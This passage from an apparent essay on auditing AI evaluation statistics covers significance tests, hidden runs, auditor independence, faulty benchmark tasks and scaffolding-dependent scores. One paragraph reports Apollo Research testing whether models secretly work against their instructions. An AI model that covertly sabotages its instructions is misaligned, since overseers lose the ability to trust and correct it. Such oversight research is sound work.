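The improvement would be 8 points, plus or minus about 19. The task-by-task comparison narrows this to plus or minus 14.5, so the 95% interval runs from −6.5 to +22.5 points. McNemar's exact test gives p = .42, so the improvement isn't statistically significant.

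No arrangement of the results could have made the difference significant. In the most favourable one, the new model solves four tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved. McNemar's exact test then gives p = .125, the chance that four coin flips all land on the same side. The bell-curve formula would give a p-value just under .05, but it is unreliable when only four tasks separate the models. An auditor who knew only how many tasks each model solved could therefore have rejected the word "significant".

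The auditor's fifth step is to ask for unreported runs. Suppose the company's log shows two earlier runs of the new model, in which it solved 26 and 28 tasks. The new model's average over all three runs is then 56.7%, and its lead over the old model's single run falls from 8 points to less than 3. The auditor can't be sure the log is complete, but could look for gaps in the run numbers if the testing software assigns them automatically.

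The auditor can now compare the wording with the evidence. Accurate wording would be: "The new model solved an average of 57% of the 50 tasks over three runs, and the old model solved 54% in one run. The test was too small to show whether the new model is better." The company may prefer to drop the claim instead.

If the tasks measured a dangerous skill, reporting "no significant increase" would be just as misleading, because the interval from the published runs includes increases of up to 22.5 points. The company would need about 335 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point improvement, assuming the models disagreed as often as they do here.

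Finally, the auditor compares the published text with the corrected draft and signs a public statement. Without this comparison, errors the auditor pointed out could still appear in print, as happened with statistical review at the emergency medicine journal. The statement should name the auditor and whoever paid for the audit, list the claims the auditor recalculated, and record any objection the company rejected. It should also state what the auditor didn't examine, such as the quality of the tasks.

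### Release dates and secret questions

Developers are usually in a hurry. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) mentions that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Longer evaluations take up the company's staff time and can interfere with the release.

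A statistical auditor needs less time than a tester, because the auditor doesn't run the model. The auditor can write the calculations weeks ahead, try them on the previous model's results and rerun them when the final scores arrive. It is harder to plan time for disagreements. For example, the auditor and the developer may disagree over whether to treat 40 questions about 10 viruses as 40 independent observations. They should settle that before the test, when neither knows which answer will favour the developer.

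If a claim is still disputed on release day, the company can publish without it and add it later. That works for a claim about programming ability, but if the claim is the company's reason for believing that the model is safe to release, the release should wait.

Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem for people who design tests, but less so for people who check the arithmetic, because formulas such as the Wilson interval work the same way for every new model.

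Secrecy also need not prevent an audit. To recompute a score or compare two models, the auditor needs only the result for each task and codes identifying the task and its group. These don't reveal the questions themselves, which may cover sensitive subjects such as bioweapons. To judge whether the groups make sense or the scoring rule fits, the auditor must read some of the questions. Charnock and colleagues describe how companies in other industries handle such access, using non-disclosure agreements, reading rooms on the company's premises and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

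More access would improve outside testers' statistics too. Testers who can use only the public version of a model may face query limits that prevent them from collecting enough data for a significant result. Some companies could also let them see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. On a multiple-choice test, a tester could then read the probability of the right answer directly instead of sampling answers. In the earlier example where 60% of the variance came from the questions, this would cut the standard error of model A's score from 1.9 to 1.5 points. This method works only when the model answers immediately, because a model that reasons first may reach a different answer each time.

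### Auditors whose clients pay them

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has an incentive to overlook problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and research into other ways of paying auditors.

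Laws already contain some of these safeguards. The European code counts evaluators as independent only if they don't depend on the company financially. California's rules bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was materially responsible for the matter under audit at that company in the previous 12 months.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells AI assurance services. Brundage and his co-authors suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

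Statistical audits are easier to supervise than most, because a second statistician with the same file should get the same interval. If an oversight body rechecked a random tenth of all audits, an auditor who approved a bad claim in each of 20 audits would have an 88% chance of having at least one of those audits rechecked. Judgements about grouping and wording are harder to recheck, since competent statisticians can disagree about them.

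The company may also try to control what the auditor publishes. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is one compromise. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their instructions, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can require Apollo to remove confidential details and some of the evidence, but not conclusions merely because they are unfavourable, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. A similar rule would suit statistical audits, though readers would still have to trust the auditor where evidence has been removed.

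### Too much reassurance

If a company printed "independently audited" at the top of a launch post, many readers would conclude that someone had found the model safe. *Evaluation Cards* raises the same concern about complete paperwork. The auditor's contract could require the company to link to the full statement, including the list of what the auditor didn't check, whenever it mentions the audit. But the contract can't control how journalists or investors describe the audit.

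An audit also gives false comfort if the company can ignore it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast). The Accord provides one such tool by requiring each company to have an independent board committee that receives auditors' reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. A statistical auditor could send unresolved objections to this committee before release. Publishing those objections would put more pressure on the company, because customers and competitors would see them.

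### Flawed questions

Objections about time, secrecy and money affect how companies should organise an audit. A harder objection is that the largest errors in AI evaluation may not be statistical, in which case a company could spend its effort calculating a precise interval around a badly wrong number.

OpenAI featured SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs, at the GPT-5 launch. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, and in September Epoch AI (2026) rated it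 "Flawed".

Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are faulty. The 59.4% is not a fair estimate for the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. Even so, 16.4% is much larger than the uncertainty from chance, which is a standard error of 1.9 points for a score of 75% on 500 tasks.

Suppose the faulty tests reject a model's correct solutions on half of the 82 tasks. Its score is then 8.2 points too low. Statisticians combine such a bias with the standard error by adding the squares, so the typical total error is

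√(8.2² + 1.9²) = 8.4 points

Four times as many tasks of the same quality would halve the standard error, but the total error would fall only to 8.3 points. A developer who responded to criticism by running a larger version of the same test would get a narrower interval, but the estimate would be hardly more accurate.

Comparing two models task by task doesn't reliably correct for faulty tests. If the tests make both models fail the same tasks, those failures cancel out. But a model that memorized the expected solution during training can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. It may then score higher than a model that programs better, and the audit would confirm that its lead is statistically significant.

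The auditor's file can still help find flawed tasks. If every strong model fails a task, or weaker models solve it more often than stronger ones, a programmer should read the task. Reading a random sample would also have exposed the problem with SWE-bench Verified. When 16.4% of tasks are faulty, a sample of 17 has a 95% chance of including at least one, while a sample of five, the European code's minimum, has a 59% chance. Whoever reads the sample would need to see the tests as well as the model's answers, and be skilled enough to recognise a correct solution that the tests reject.

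An audit should therefore have a specialist read a small sample of the benchmark's tasks, even though this goes beyond checking statistics. If the specialist finds a faulty task among the first few, the auditor should not approve any claim based on the benchmark until someone has checked more of it.

### Two scores for the same model

A score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, gives two results for the model on the foundation's puzzle benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which doesn't favour any company, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information in the model's context.

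The scores differ by 37 points, and an ordinary confidence interval around either one would not reflect that difference, because it is calculated with the software held fixed.

Both scores can be correct, and each is useful for a different purpose. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare the model with other companies' models. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's features might learn more from the 99.9%. In a test of hacking ability, the higher score would matter more, because attackers can build or buy better software too. Under the European code, companies should therefore bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

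If a chart compared Astra's 99.9% with other models' scores from the standard software, the comparison would be unfair, and an auditor who recorded the software used for each score would catch it. But if nobody had tried the second set-up, the auditor would have found a correctly calculated 62.7% and had no reason to object. Only someone who worked on the model could have discovered how much better it could do.

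These examples suggest that a company with a limited budget for outside checks should spend most of it on the tasks and the set-up, especially when a benchmark is new. Checking the statistics matters more when specialists have already vetted the tasks and both models run on the same software. Many of the remaining flaws then affect both scores alike, and chance becomes a more important reason to doubt a small lead.

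Recalculation also takes little work once the file exists, and it finds errors that the other checks can't. A specialist could read all 50 laboratory tasks, confirm that every one was sound and still not notice that a lead of four tasks was too small to rule out chance.
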